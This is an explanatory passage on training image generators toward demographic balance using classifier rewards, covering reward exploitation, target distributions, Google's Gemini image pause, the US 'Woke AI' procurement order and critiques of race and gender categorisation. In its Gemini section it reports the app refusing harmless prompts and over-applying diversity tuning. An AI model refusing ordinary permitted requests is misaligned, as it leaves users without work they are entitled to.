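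Direct evidence of stereotyping is scarce, but there are signs that training changes more than the attributes it targets. When Shen and colleagues trained for gender and race together, the share of people whom an age classifier labelled as old (roughly 40 and over) fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, although age was not a target. The additional women may have been younger than the men they replaced, or younger faces may have received clearer gender labels.

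When the team added an age target of 25% old and 75% young, it anticipated that a generator could meet the separate targets for age, gender and race by making all the White women young and all the Black men old. The team therefore applied the age target within each combination of gender and race. The overall share of old people came to 24.8%, and the gender and race results stayed as good as before. This method can prevent stereotyped combinations of labelled attributes, but it doesn't address hair, make-up or clothing unless those are labelled too.

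Training can also produce the opposite of a stereotype, a picture that blends male and female characteristics. Shen and colleagues noticed more of these pictures after training on occupations, sports and other descriptions together than after training on one type of prompt. Chen and Foussereau had a similar impression of their generator. Such faces may appeal to some users, but they could also be a compromise that gets the desired label while changing the rest of the picture as little as possible.

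### How well the safeguards work

Training only the text encoder changes how prompts are encoded but leaves the denoising network fixed, so the network cannot learn a new way to draw skin. This should restrict the generator to kinds of picture it could already make, which is why Shen and colleagues recommend it.

It did not prevent every fault. The researchers compared the original Stable Diffusion with a version whose text encoder they had trained to balance gender and race, using 19 prompts from real users and six images per prompt. The lead author thought the trained version's images were sometimes less natural. One face had an odd texture, some cartoons were noisier, and the likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg seemed worse. The sample was small, and the original model also produced some unnatural images.

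A KL penalty discourages the generator from changing, whether the change is helpful or harmful. Chen and colleagues and Onoda and colleagues both set its weight at 0.05. In Onoda and colleagues' race experiment, removing the penalty did no visible harm, and the scores from all three labellers rose by about 0.02. This is weak evidence for or against the penalty, because it comes from a single run, and runs with the penalty differ from one another by nearly as much. The penalty may matter more in longer training, where the generator has more time to drift.

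The image loss in direct fine-tuning could favour the wrong kind of change, because adjusting a man's skin texture alters the picture less than replacing him with a woman. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem, but do not remove it, by applying a lower penalty to faces that need to change.

Training against two or more classifiers makes it harder for the generator to exploit a weakness in only one, but gives less protection against weaknesses they share. When Hong and colleagues combined the preference reward with the object detector, training was more stable than with either alone, but the pictures still had over-saturated colours and distorted objects, and neither reward reliably detected the distortion.

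For demographic training, a good combination would include classifiers trained on different data. But a classifier used to train the generator can no longer serve as a held-out evaluator. If Onoda and colleagues had trained against CLIP, FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL together, they could not have used any of the three to produce the evidence above.

The classifier's accuracy probably matters too. Ba and colleagues argue that inaccurate reward models are easier to exploit because more of the features they respond to don't matter to people. In their tests, CLIP correctly predicted which of two images people would prefer only 60.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best model. Those figures concern general preference, but the same reasoning should apply to a race classifier that often confuses two categories.

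**Stopping early.** Ba and colleagues also trained a generator against CLIP alone and tracked how other models scored it. HPS and HP predict human preferences. ICT, another reward model, responds more to the match between image and text in this experiment. The table shows the change in each score from the original generator.

| Training step | CLIP (used in training) | ICT | HPS | HP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
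| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have avoided nearly all of the damage. A researcher who checked only the CLIP score or only ICT would have missed this, because both kept improving throughout. Early stopping therefore requires a held-out evaluator that detects the particular fault, and Ba and colleagues point out that stopping early does not remove the fault's cause.

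Onoda and colleagues reported results after 360 updates in every run, which avoids picking whichever version happens to score best. Shen and colleagues saved their generator every 200 steps and reported the best version. If researchers choose that version by classifier scores, they may pick the one that best exploits the classifier.

Hong and colleagues added a reward based on a vision-language model's answer to whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. They needed only about 200 example images to find good wording for the question. The resulting score was higher for the faultless image in 161 of the 202 pairs. On a separate benchmark, adding this reward to the preference reward raised the realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

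A similar reward could probably catch much of the damaged skin that Shen and colleagues found, but it would not catch a realistic picture of a man whom the classifier labels a woman.

A sudden gap between two classifiers during training can be a sign of a problem. Ba and colleagues recommend looking at individual images, because averages can hide failures. They count how many images improve on every reward and how many get worse on every reward. Their training system also uses a vision-language model to look for early signs of collapse. If the model finds any, the system drops the failing reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

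A demographic version could compare labels before and after training for pictures made from the same initial noise. If CLIP's label changes from White to Black but FairFace's and Qwen2.5-VL's labels do not, the picture is worth inspecting. The overall shares could look correct even if many pictures had this problem. The check would still miss stereotyped pictures, because all three models would give them the same label.

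### A test that could separate the explanations

Evidence of how people perceive the pictures is still missing. To collect it, a researcher could generate pairs of pictures, using the original generator for one and the trained generator for the other, with both starting from the same random noise. The study would use 500 pairs in which the training classifier's label changed and 500 in which it did not, as controls. Viewers from several backgrounds would see the pictures one at a time, without knowing which generator made them, and report the race and gender they perceive. They would need an "unsure" option so that they don't have to guess when a face is ambiguous.

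A researcher cannot tell the intended change from a stereotype using labels alone. Viewers would also have to record visible details such as hair length, make-up, clothing, skin tone and lighting. The researcher could then compare equal numbers of women from the original and trained generators' pictures to check whether those from the trained generator vary as much.

The researcher could get another clue by slightly blurring each picture, which removes fine texture, and running the classifier again. Blurring can change labels for other reasons, so the researcher would compare the results with those for the original generator's pictures.

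| Explanation | Viewers' labels | Classifier's label after slight blurring | Variety within each category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended change | Change along with the classifier's | Usually stays | About the same as before |
| Classifier-specific cue | Mostly stay as they were | Often returns to the old label | Little change in visible details |
| Stereotyped cue | Change along with the classifier's | Usually stays | Narrower than before |

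If viewers agreed with the new label in 400 of the 500 changed pictures, about 80% of the label changes would be real, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. Editing the pictures could then show which details affect the label. For example, if shortening a woman's hair and removing her make-up changes her label to "man", the label depended heavily on those two cues.

With five viewers per picture and ten seconds per answer, labelling the trained generator's 1,000 pictures would take about 14 hours of viewing time. Labelling the original pictures would take another 14 hours, and recording the visible details would add more time.

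## Who decides the target distribution

If viewers agreed with every label a classifier assigned, a developer would know that, say, 57% of a generator's faces look White and 3% look Black, but would still have to choose what shares to aim for. The classifier's scores become a training signal only after someone has set a target, and training works in much the same way whatever the target is.

Researchers have mostly chosen equal shares for each group so far. Shen and colleagues call their target "user-defined", but the user is whoever trains the model, and one training run took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Someone who types a prompt into the finished generator gets the shares the trainer picked, and may not know what they are.

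### Equal shares

Giving every category an equal share requires no population statistics and no choice of country. It also gives each category a good chance of appearing in a small set of pictures. For a prompt such as "a person walking a dog", no particular type of person is correct, so a wide range of people is probably more useful than one type repeated.

The main weakness is that the target depends on the label set. With FairFace's seven race labels, equal shares would make White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces 43% of the total. With Shen and colleagues' merged list, they would make up only 25%. Merging the labels lowered their share, though nobody argued that these groups should appear less often.

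Equal shares also don't match the population of any particular country. The mismatch matters little in a picture of an imaginary dog walker, but more in one that readers will take as information about a real profession.

### Shares in an occupation or country

A developer could instead base the target on real statistics. If women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation and a generator draws them 5% of the time, a target of 30% removes the generator's exaggeration of the imbalance without introducing a new inaccuracy. Critics can check such a target against a published source, which they cannot do with a target based on someone's idea of fairness.

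But the developer has to choose a population. Software engineers in the United States and in India look different on average, and a prompt for "a software engineer" rarely names a country. The workforce of one occupation also differs from the workforce as a whole, and both change over time.

Official statistics usually record how people identify, while a classifier of perceived race predicts how they look to others. Someone who ticks "Hispanic" on a census form may look White to most viewers, so even a perfect classifier would give a lower Latino share than the census for the same people. Training the generator until the classifier's output matches the census figure would make too many faces look Latino.

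Matching real shares is also morally objectionable to some extent, because those shares partly reflect past exclusion, and a generator that copies them will keep showing people that certain jobs belong to certain groups. Small groups may hardly appear. If women make up 3% of an occupation and the generator matches this exactly, 61% of 16-image sets will contain no woman.

### Shares that depend on the prompt

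The third option is to vary the target with the prompt. A developer might use equal shares for "a dog walker", but a target in which nearly everyone looks East Asian for "a village wedding in Korea in 1900". This avoids the most obvious errors of a single rule. The coverage reward of Onoda and colleagues supports this because each category has a weight that can differ from prompt to prompt, although they set every weight to 1 in their image experiments.

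Deciding which prompts imply a group is difficult. "A Viking" does so for historical reasons, while "a drug dealer" may bring a group to mind only because of a stereotype, and a system that learned from ordinary text and pictures could easily treat the two alike. Someone also has to decide for thousands of prompts, or build a model to do it. Outsiders would find thousands of separate targets much harder to examine than a single rule.

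### Training towards an unequal target

Training can reach an unequal target distribution. Shen and colleagues aimed for 75% young and 25% old people in every occupation, and measured 24.8% old people overall.

The average makes this look easier than it was, because the original model was already fairly close, at about 20%. The larger change was in the differences between occupations. The original model drew all senators as old but rarely drew old people for many other jobs. Training reduced the standard deviation across occupations from 26 percentage points to 9.

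The method worked, but the target was odd for some of these jobs. Nearly all real US senators are at least 40, which is roughly where the researchers drew the line between young and old. A generator that makes only a quarter of its senators old is less realistic than the original. The researchers chose the 75/25 split to show that they could control the distribution, so the mismatch isn't a flaw in the experiment, but a commercial developer could mistakenly choose a similarly unrealistic target for a real product.

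An unequal target takes more care with coverage training, because the weights are not shares. Suppose there are five categories and a developer wants 60% of faces in one and 10% in each of the others. In the simplest case, where every image clearly belongs to one category and there is no KL penalty, the formula that Onoda and colleagues derive gives

weight of a category ∝ 1 ÷ (1 − target share)<sup>k−1</sup>,

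where *k* is the set size. With *k* = 5, the large category needs about 26 times the weight of each of the others, not six times. The developer would also have to recalculate the weights after changing *k*. In a simulation with nine categories, Onoda and colleagues gave one rare category eight times the weight of the others. Its share ended well above one-ninth when the sets were small, but moved back towards one-ninth as they grew.

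### Separate or joint balance

Setting a target for race does not set one for gender. In Shen and colleagues' race-only run, the gender gap rose from 0.67 before training to 0.74 after. The gap varies widely between occupations, so a rise of this size in one run could be chance.

Balancing race and gender separately can still leave out some combinations. If five of ten people are White men and the other five are Black women, race and gender are both evenly split, but there are no White women or Black men. Shen and colleagues therefore also measured the average difference in frequency between the eight combinations of gender and race. This measure cannot exceed 0.25, and the original model scored 0.21. Training for gender alone reduced the score to 0.20, training for race alone to 0.14, and training for both to 0.06.

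Joint targets become harder to meet as the number of combinations grows. Five race labels and two gender labels make ten combinations. If a generator produced each with equal probability, only 7% of its 16-image batches would contain all ten. Adding two age groups would make 20 combinations, more than a batch of 16 could hold. In Onoda and colleagues' joint experiment, training raised the share of batches containing the rarest combination from 13.5% to 23.8%, but the average number of combinations in a batch rose only from 4.48 to 4.62.

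### Pooled or per-prompt balance

A developer also has to decide whether the target applies to each prompt or to all prompts together. A generator could draw every ecologist as White, every bookkeeper as Black, and so on through five occupations, with a different race for each. Its pooled shares would be exactly equal and its Fairness Score would be 1, even though each prompt would produce people of only one race.

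No tested model is this extreme, but pooled and per-prompt results differ considerably. The table shows Onoda and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, based on FairFace's labels for 16 images of each of 200 occupations. The last row is calculated for an imaginary generator with equal shares for every prompt.

| Generator | Pooled Fairness Score | Batches with all five race labels | Average number of labels per batch |
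| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.494 | 9% | 3.32 |
| Trained with each image scored alone | 0.521 | 15.5% | 3.52 |
| Trained with counts | 0.561 | 16.7% | 3.58 |
| Trained for coverage | 0.771 | 19.2% | 3.70 |
| Equal shares for every prompt | 1 | 86% | 4.86 |

Coverage training has by far the best pooled score of the trained models, but its lead in the other two columns is small. Scoring each image alone barely changed the pooled score, but it produced more than half of the improvement in batches with all five labels.

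Per-prompt balance is better for someone who asks for several pictures of an ecologist. Pooled balance may be enough if the concern is all the images that reach the public, and it lets those images reflect real differences between occupations. But the pooled score depends on the choice of prompts, and here it gives every occupation equal weight, regardless of how often people request it.

### The Gemini episode

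In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to draw white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the day after the pause in a blog post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. However, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that the app should follow a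 request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" and should accurately depict people in particular cultural or historical settings.

Google had a sensible reason for wanting a range of people when the prompt asked for football players, but it was wrong to apply the same aim to prompts that imply a particular group. Raghavan does not describe how the tuning worked, and it is not known whether a classifier reward played any part. Other methods, such as rewriting users' prompts, could have had the same effect.

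A classifier reward could fail in the same way, though. Even if the classifier correctly labels a generated Viking as Black, a reward for equal shares would encourage more such pictures. Onoda and colleagues accept that their equal target suits prompts that leave appearance open, such as occupations, but not prompts whose context implies a group.

Leaving historical prompts out of the training set may not be enough, because the changed weights affect every prompt. Onoda and colleagues checked for one kind of side effect by testing 80 prompts that involve no people, such as landscapes and empty rooms, and the trained model did not add people to the images. A similar test with Vikings, popes and named individuals would take little effort and would show whether the correction also affects images that nobody meant to change.

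### The US procurement order

The dispute over Gemini later influenced government policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that restricts what federal agencies may buy. According to its opening section, one developer had trained a model to put diversity ahead of accuracy, so that requests for popes, Vikings or America's Founding Fathers produced people of the wrong race or sex, and another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. The order names no products, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the image examples to Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

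The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it objects to. Read literally, this phrase covers much more than depictions of historical figures. Training a generator to draw more Black ecologists deliberately changes racial representation, even though it doesn't alter any real person's race.

The binding rules are narrower than the order's opening section. They apply only to large language models, which the order defines as models that generate natural-language responses, so a stand-alone image generator falls outside them. The rules require models to respond truthfully to prompts that seek "factual information or analysis" and to be neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also directs officials to let vendors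 meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as specifications and evaluations. If an agency did apply the rules to an image generator, a developer who published the target distribution, or let users choose it, would probably have a stronger case than one who kept it secret.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to federal agencies in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. According to a passage quoted by CDO Magazine, agencies must consider whether to apply the guidance's requirements to other kinds of AI model that they buy. The rules for image generators could therefore differ between agencies. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, according to Digital Policy Alert.

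To implement the order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted contract terms. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to parts of them, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute (Will, August 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued its AI purchasing policy around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its own purchasing officials guidance in support of the order (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

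The order treats deliberate changes to representation as a departure from the truth. This is persuasive for the Founding Fathers, whose appearance is documented, but much less so for an unnamed ecologist, because the uncorrected output isn't an accurate record either. If a generator exaggerates real differences between occupations, correcting the skew can make the output more accurate as well as fairer, which supports Shen and colleagues' case for doing so. But accuracy justifies correcting the output only as far as the real shares. Moving from there to equal shares needs a different justification, such as giving users a range of options or not discouraging people from a career.

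### Rewards that leave demographics out

Training only for image quality would avoid this dispute only if ordinary quality rewards were neutral about the people in a picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, using widely used reward models including CLIP, PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences.

In their first experiments, the researchers kept the generator's weights fixed and adjusted the starting noise of a single picture. In each of 100 rounds, the software calculated which small change to the noise would raise the reward, then generated the picture again. The researchers did this with three fast generators that each make an image in one step.

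One experiment used non-sexual prompts about 35 everyday activities and objects, such as "full body photo of a Black female person riding a bike". Another classifier checked each picture for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. After optimization for PickScore, the share of pictures that failed this check rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

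The second experiment used 15 occupations and prompts that didn't mention race or gender. The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator produce a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman for "a doctor". They then optimized the noise for each reward and compared the person's perceived race before and after. They labeled race by using CLIP to match each picture with the average portrait of people who self-identified as Asian, Black, Latino or White.

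| Reward | Non-White people who became White |
| --- | --- |
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White people nearly always stayed White. Gender also changed. More than 39% of women became men under ImageReward, and more than 26% did under CLIP.

These percentages may overstate the effect in normal use. The researchers had to search for unusual starting noise because the generators rarely drew such people for a neutral prompt, so almost any further change might push the picture back towards the generator's usual output. However, when they optimized to lower the reward instead of raising it, non-White people mostly kept their perceived race. This suggests that the direction of the reward matters, not just the fact that the picture was changed. The labels also come from CLIP, which makes mistakes about race and in one case was also the reward.

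A second set of tests involves no optimization, so it avoids the problem of unusual noise. The researchers scored sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest average rank and Asian people the lowest, even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the scores partly followed the US labour market, with people tending to score higher for jobs done mostly by their own gender. The only exceptions were a substantial number of jobs done mostly by women for which men scored higher. Some pictures also differed in details such as earrings or background, but the pattern appeared across several datasets.

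Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights for every picture rather than the noise for one. In the October 2026 audit of fine-tuning for PickScore, faces labelled non-white often came out labelled white, which suggests that the problem carries over to fine-tuning.

Training for quality alone therefore still pushes the generator towards some mix of people, although nobody specified that mix. For PickScore, the push comes from anonymous website visitors who entered prompts and clicked on the picture they liked better, without deciding what share of generated doctors should be women.

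## Objections to turning identity into categories, and the replies

A target distribution, whether it comes from a census or a developer's idea of fairness, requires a list of categories and a way to assign faces to them. Some scholars object to this step itself. Most of their objections would apply even if classifiers agreed perfectly with human viewers, because the objections concern what race and gender are, who is missing from the list, and what else people can do with the software.

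### Race and gender as more than appearance

Hanna and colleagues describe race as "relational and as a property of institutions, organizations, and larger structures". On this view, people have a race because laws, employers and neighbours attach consequences to certain features and ancestries. For many people, gender is a matter of self-understanding, which need not match their body. A picture contains neither the institutions nor the self-understanding, so the critics conclude that a classifier cannot detect race or gender in it, however often its output matches its training labels.

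American citizenship law illustrates how little a person's appearance settles their race. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) recounts two cases from a time when an immigrant's right to become a citizen could depend on being white. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian man, holding that he was Caucasian but not white. Race can also change when a person moves, even though their appearance does not. Someone of European ancestry who moves from Latin America to the United States becomes Hispanic on arrival.

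Os Keyes makes a related case about gender in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), which examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender never changes, and that the body determines it. According to Privacy International's summary of the results, *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers assumed two genders and more than 70% assumed that gender is fixed. Among the papers mainly about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

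The assumption that there are only two genders applies directly to image generators, since Shen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Onoda and colleagues all use only the labels male and female. The assumption that gender is fixed matters much less, because a generated person can't transition later.

### How far perception answers the objection

Defenders of these classifiers usually make no claim to detect identity and argue that perception is what matters, since a picture affects people through what they see. Benthall and Haynes themselves note that people assign a race to anyone a system depicts, using visible features, dress and context. Abdel Magid and colleagues add that self-identification has no meaning for a synthetic person.

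This reply seems right for an anonymous ecologist. It works less well elsewhere, and even its supporters find it hard to apply consistently. Abdel Magid and colleagues say that they measure perceived presentation, but their reference portraits show people who stated their own race. "Latino" in their results therefore means "scored by CLIP as similar to people who call themselves Latino". Viewers might well disagree with that label, because plenty of people who call themselves Latino don't look Latino to strangers.

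Another objection is that viewers in different places use different categories. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, object that the usual lists are American and that race categories are not commonly used in Europe. According to Benthall and Haynes, Latin American countries with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category, while categories in those without that history centre more on who is Indigenous. A viewer from one of the latter countries may first notice whether a generated face looks Indigenous, which none of the label sets in these experiments records. Perceived race depends on who is judging, and so far the judgments have mostly come from models trained on labels or captions of uncertain origin.

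The reply fails when the picture shows a real person. People ask generators for pictures of named individuals, and some products let them edit photographs of themselves. If training for balance changed the person's apparent race or gender, the picture would misrepresent them. A developer could check for this by running the same photographs through the generator before and after this training and asking the people in them to compare the results.

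A deeper objection is that pictures help to form the perceptions that the classifier is supposed to predict. With an ordinary image generator, viewers decide what race a person appears to be. When the generator is trained against a classifier, software also assigns race, and its labels shape the pictures. Benthall and Haynes warn that using racial categories to correct unfairness "reifies" them, making a social convention look like a fact of nature. If a generator reaches its target by drawing five easily recognisable types of person, its users may become more convinced that there are five types.

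It is unclear how much this matters. Benthall and Haynes are concerned with segregation in housing, schools and jobs, which surely does more to keep racial categories alive than a set of stock portraits does. They also concede that ignoring race has a drawback, because a system that learns from an unequal society will reproduce the inequality. Users also learn something about race from an uncorrected generator that depicts professionals as mostly White.

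### People outside the list

A second objection is that the categories leave out some people, such as those who look Middle Eastern, Indigenous or androgynous. Training doesn't reward the generator for depicting them, so they may become rarer in its images. In an audit, the same omission would only leave a gap in the results.

The coverage reward used by Onoda and colleagues shows how. Suppose most viewers would say a face looks Middle Eastern. CLIP has to divide its scores among the five listed races, and gives the face 0.4 for White, 0.4 for Latino and 0.2 for the other three combined. If no other face in the set looks clearly Latino, this one receives some reward as the best available example. Once the set contains a clear example of every listed race, this face receives none. Training compares each image with the others in its batch, so faces like this one then tend to become less common.

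Other rewards treat ambiguous faces differently. A count-based reward depends only on a face's top label, so it doesn't penalize ambiguous faces, but it doesn't stop them from disappearing either. Direct fine-tuning pushes androgynous faces towards their target gender, because a face that the classifier rates as equally likely to be a man or a woman has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for a face rated 95% likely to fit its target. But Shen and colleagues skip images whose target changes too often between random draws. In a balanced batch, these are the faces in the middle of the ranking, which are also the most androgynous.

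The formulas therefore don't determine what happens, and the observations so far suggest the opposite for gender. Shen and colleagues, like Chen and Foussereau, had the impression that faces blending male and female features became more common after training.

The main experiments provide no measurement for race. Onoda and colleagues state that identities outside their categories are "neither measured nor optimized". Chen and colleagues' merged group could hide a loss of Middle Eastern faces. Their benchmark also lets the classifier abstain when it is unsure, which could remove ambiguous faces from the count.

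The existing data may provide part of the answer. FairFace returns a Middle Eastern score for every face, but Onoda and colleagues discard it before computing their results. Comparing the average of that score before and after training would take almost no extra work. The average seems likely to have fallen, because CLIP probably labels many Middle Eastern faces White, and training reduced the White category most. This is a guess, and FairFace's own mistakes about Middle Eastern faces would limit what the comparison could prove.

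Defenders of the method reply that more categories can be added. Onoda and colleagues write that Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial appearances could become additional targets, given a reliable score for each. This is more realistic for some groups than for others.

| Group | What the present lists do | What adding the group would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle Eastern people | Merge them with Latino or White people, or discard the score | Little, since FairFace already has a label, though an imperfect one |
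| Indigenous people | Provide no label | New photographs, and viewers who agree on the label |
| Multiracial people | Force a single top label | Scores that allow several labels for one face |
| Non-binary people | Label everyone male or female | A visible sign of being non-binary, which does not exist |

The US census shows that changing racial categories can make things better or worse for multiracial people. In 1890 it had a category for people with "one-fourth black blood". By 1930 it used the "one drop" rule, under which any African ancestry made a person Black. Since 2000 people have been able to mark more than one race. A classifier could follow the modern rule by judging each category separately, as Qwen2.5-VL does in the tests by Onoda and colleagues, and training could then reward a face classified as both Black and Asian.

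Non-binary people pose a different problem, because no set of appearance categories can include them. Some look androgynous, but many do not. Adding an "androgynous" label would produce more androgynous pictures, which may be worth having, but counting those pictures as the non-binary share would create a new stereotype.

Longer lists of categories also require more images. Onoda and colleagues need more per prompt as the number of categories grows, and users would see more batches with a category missing. If images were equally likely to show each of seven races instead of five, the proportion of 16-image batches missing at least one race would rise from about one in seven to about half.

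The other part of the reply is that doing nothing leaves the present skew in place. This is a good argument for training where the groups on the list are concerned. In the run described earlier, the share of faces that FairFace labelled Black more than doubled, which would not have happened if the developers had waited for a perfect list. The argument is weaker for Indigenous users, whose group is not on the list and might appear no more often after training, or even less often. A developer could reduce the risk to unlisted groups by checking how often they appear before and after training, even without a target for them, and rejecting any version of the generator in which they become rarer.

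### A tool that also works on real people

A classifier that can guide training can usually label photographs as well. Chen and colleagues tested SpaFreq on real photographs to confirm that it generalises beyond synthetic ones. This was sensible scientific practice, but it also showed that the classifier could sort real people. Once others have a copy, its makers have little control over how they use it. Benthall and Haynes make the same point about racial labels in datasets, which can be put to racist use even when the people who collected them had anti-racist aims.

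VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports a mild case, in which ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount for International Women's Day. A trans woman misclassified as a man would have paid full price. Keyes found more threatening proposals for systems that would raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom or changing room. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Keyes quotes, warned that mistaking a man for a woman "could result in allowing suspicious or threatening activity". Keyes found this disturbingly close to the arguments for laws that bar trans people from bathrooms.

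Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories show that a category created for one purpose can be used for another, even without a face classifier. Benthall and Haynes describe how the company sorted American users into these categories based on the pages and posts they engaged with, so that advertisers could reach particular audiences. Journalists at ProPublica then found that advertisers could use the feature to hide housing advertisements from Black, Asian and Hispanic users, which is illegal. Facebook withdrew the feature, which made this kind of abuse harder, but later research found other ways to discriminate on the platform.

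In response to the danger of misuse, Chen and colleagues say that they use SpaFreq only to assess groups of images, never to profile individuals. They also promise to release their materials under research-only licences.

Chen and colleagues use the labels at the group level, but the software doesn't limit others to that use. It labels each face separately before anyone adds up the totals, so someone who wanted the label of a single face could read it.

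A licence has more force, but it binds only those who accept it, and usually only the owner of the rights can enforce it. A landlord or police force that used the classifier in private would be hard to catch, and the people they classified would probably have no claim under the licence. A research-only licence also conflicts with the purpose of the work, because companies that obeyed it could not use SpaFreq to correct the commercial generators that most people use.

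A better defence is that these projects add little to what is already possible. Onoda and colleagues turned CLIP, which anyone can download, into a race classifier by writing 34 short phrases, without training any demographic classifier. CLIP would sort photographs just as easily. By the same reasoning, refusing to build SpaFreq would protect very few people. The argument gets weaker as classifiers improve, because a tool that classifies 92% of generated faces correctly is more tempting to misuse than one that confuses White and Latino faces nearly half the time.

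### Consent for face photographs

The classifiers learn from photographs of people who had no part in the project. A photographer can license a picture posted on Flickr, FairFace's main source, but the licence doesn't show that the people in it agreed to have strangers label their race. Chen and colleagues reused public collections and added about 2,000 portraits they had gathered. They promise that the datasets they release will comply with consent and privacy rules, but nobody can easily ask the tens of thousands of people in the older collections for consent.

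The clearest case of harm concerns trans people. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018) describes a dataset that researchers assembled from online videos in which trans people had shared a personal experience. The researchers used the videos without those people's knowledge, to study how well face recognition copes with gender transition. They also suggested that people could use hormone therapy, which is medical care for trans people, to disguise themselves from such systems.

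A project can avoid this by paying volunteers and letting them describe themselves, as Sony did for its FHIBE dataset, but this costs more per face and produces smaller collections. Generated faces made up about a sixth of SpaFreq's training images, but they do not fully avoid the problem because their generators were also trained on photographs of real people.

### What trans people said about gender recognition

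Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 trans people, who are among those gender recognition affects most. Three of them worked in technology. In telephone interviews averaging about 85 minutes, the researchers described uses in marketing, security and robotics, chosen not to seem obviously good or bad. The participants' views were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as their gender, and worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered.

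Many participants were already being misgendered by other people. One found it exhausting to go out and be misgendered, and tried to hide whatever feature had caused it. Three non-binary participants said that strangers never got their gender right. This is a reason to doubt that perceived gender could ever include them, since the people perceiving them do not have a non-binary category.

The interviews also support the view that appearance matters. Five participants said that technology, particularly online spaces, gave them more control over how others saw them. One trans man chose the angle of his jaw in photographs to look more masculine, using the visible cues that viewers rely on. He and the others objected to a machine judging them without their input.

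Thirteen people recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres cannot speak for everyone. Keyes, who is trans, likewise warns against treating one researcher's account as "the trans view". The participants were also asked about classifying real people. They could, without contradiction, want more varied generated pictures and still oppose the spread of the classifiers used to produce them.

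### Showing discrimination without categories

The strongest argument for keeping categories is that nobody can show unequal treatment without them. Showing that a generator favours one group means comparing groups, and someone has to decide who belongs to each. Leaving race out of a system doesn't make its results equal. COMPAS, the reoffending software mentioned earlier, did not take race as an input, but ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants, a finding the software's makers disputed. ProPublica could make the comparison only because the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had recorded each defendant's race.

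The same applies to pictures. Without labels for perceived race, Abdel Magid and colleagues could not have found that optimizing pictures for some quality rewards turned most of the non-White people in them White. Khan and Fu are sceptical of racial labels in computer vision, but they accept that measuring fairness in practice means referring to real-world groups, "however loosely".

Most of the critics, including Hanna and colleagues, accept that researchers need racial categories to find out whether a system works worse for some people. Hanna and colleagues write that race "cannot and should not be done away with entirely", but they ask researchers to take more care over how people are categorized. When they contacted Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, he did not know how Broward County had decided each defendant's race. The county might have asked the defendants, copied other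 records or relied on an officer's impression, and how to interpret the racial disparity ProPublica reported depends partly on which method it used.

Benthall and Haynes want a record of who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. This would be easy for generated images, since the software could record the classifier, its version and its list of categories. The main change would be in how people report results. They would write "FairFace labelled 8.4% of the faces Black", which others can check, instead of "8.4% of the people were Black", which presents the classifier's output as fact.

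They also propose a way to avoid racial categories. An algorithm would look for groups that society has segregated, for example by neighbourhood, and a fairness correction would then treat those groups alike without naming any race. Hanna and colleagues doubt that this would work, because people would read the groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results. The method would also be hard to apply to image generators, because a person in a generated image has no address and the algorithm could use only appearance.

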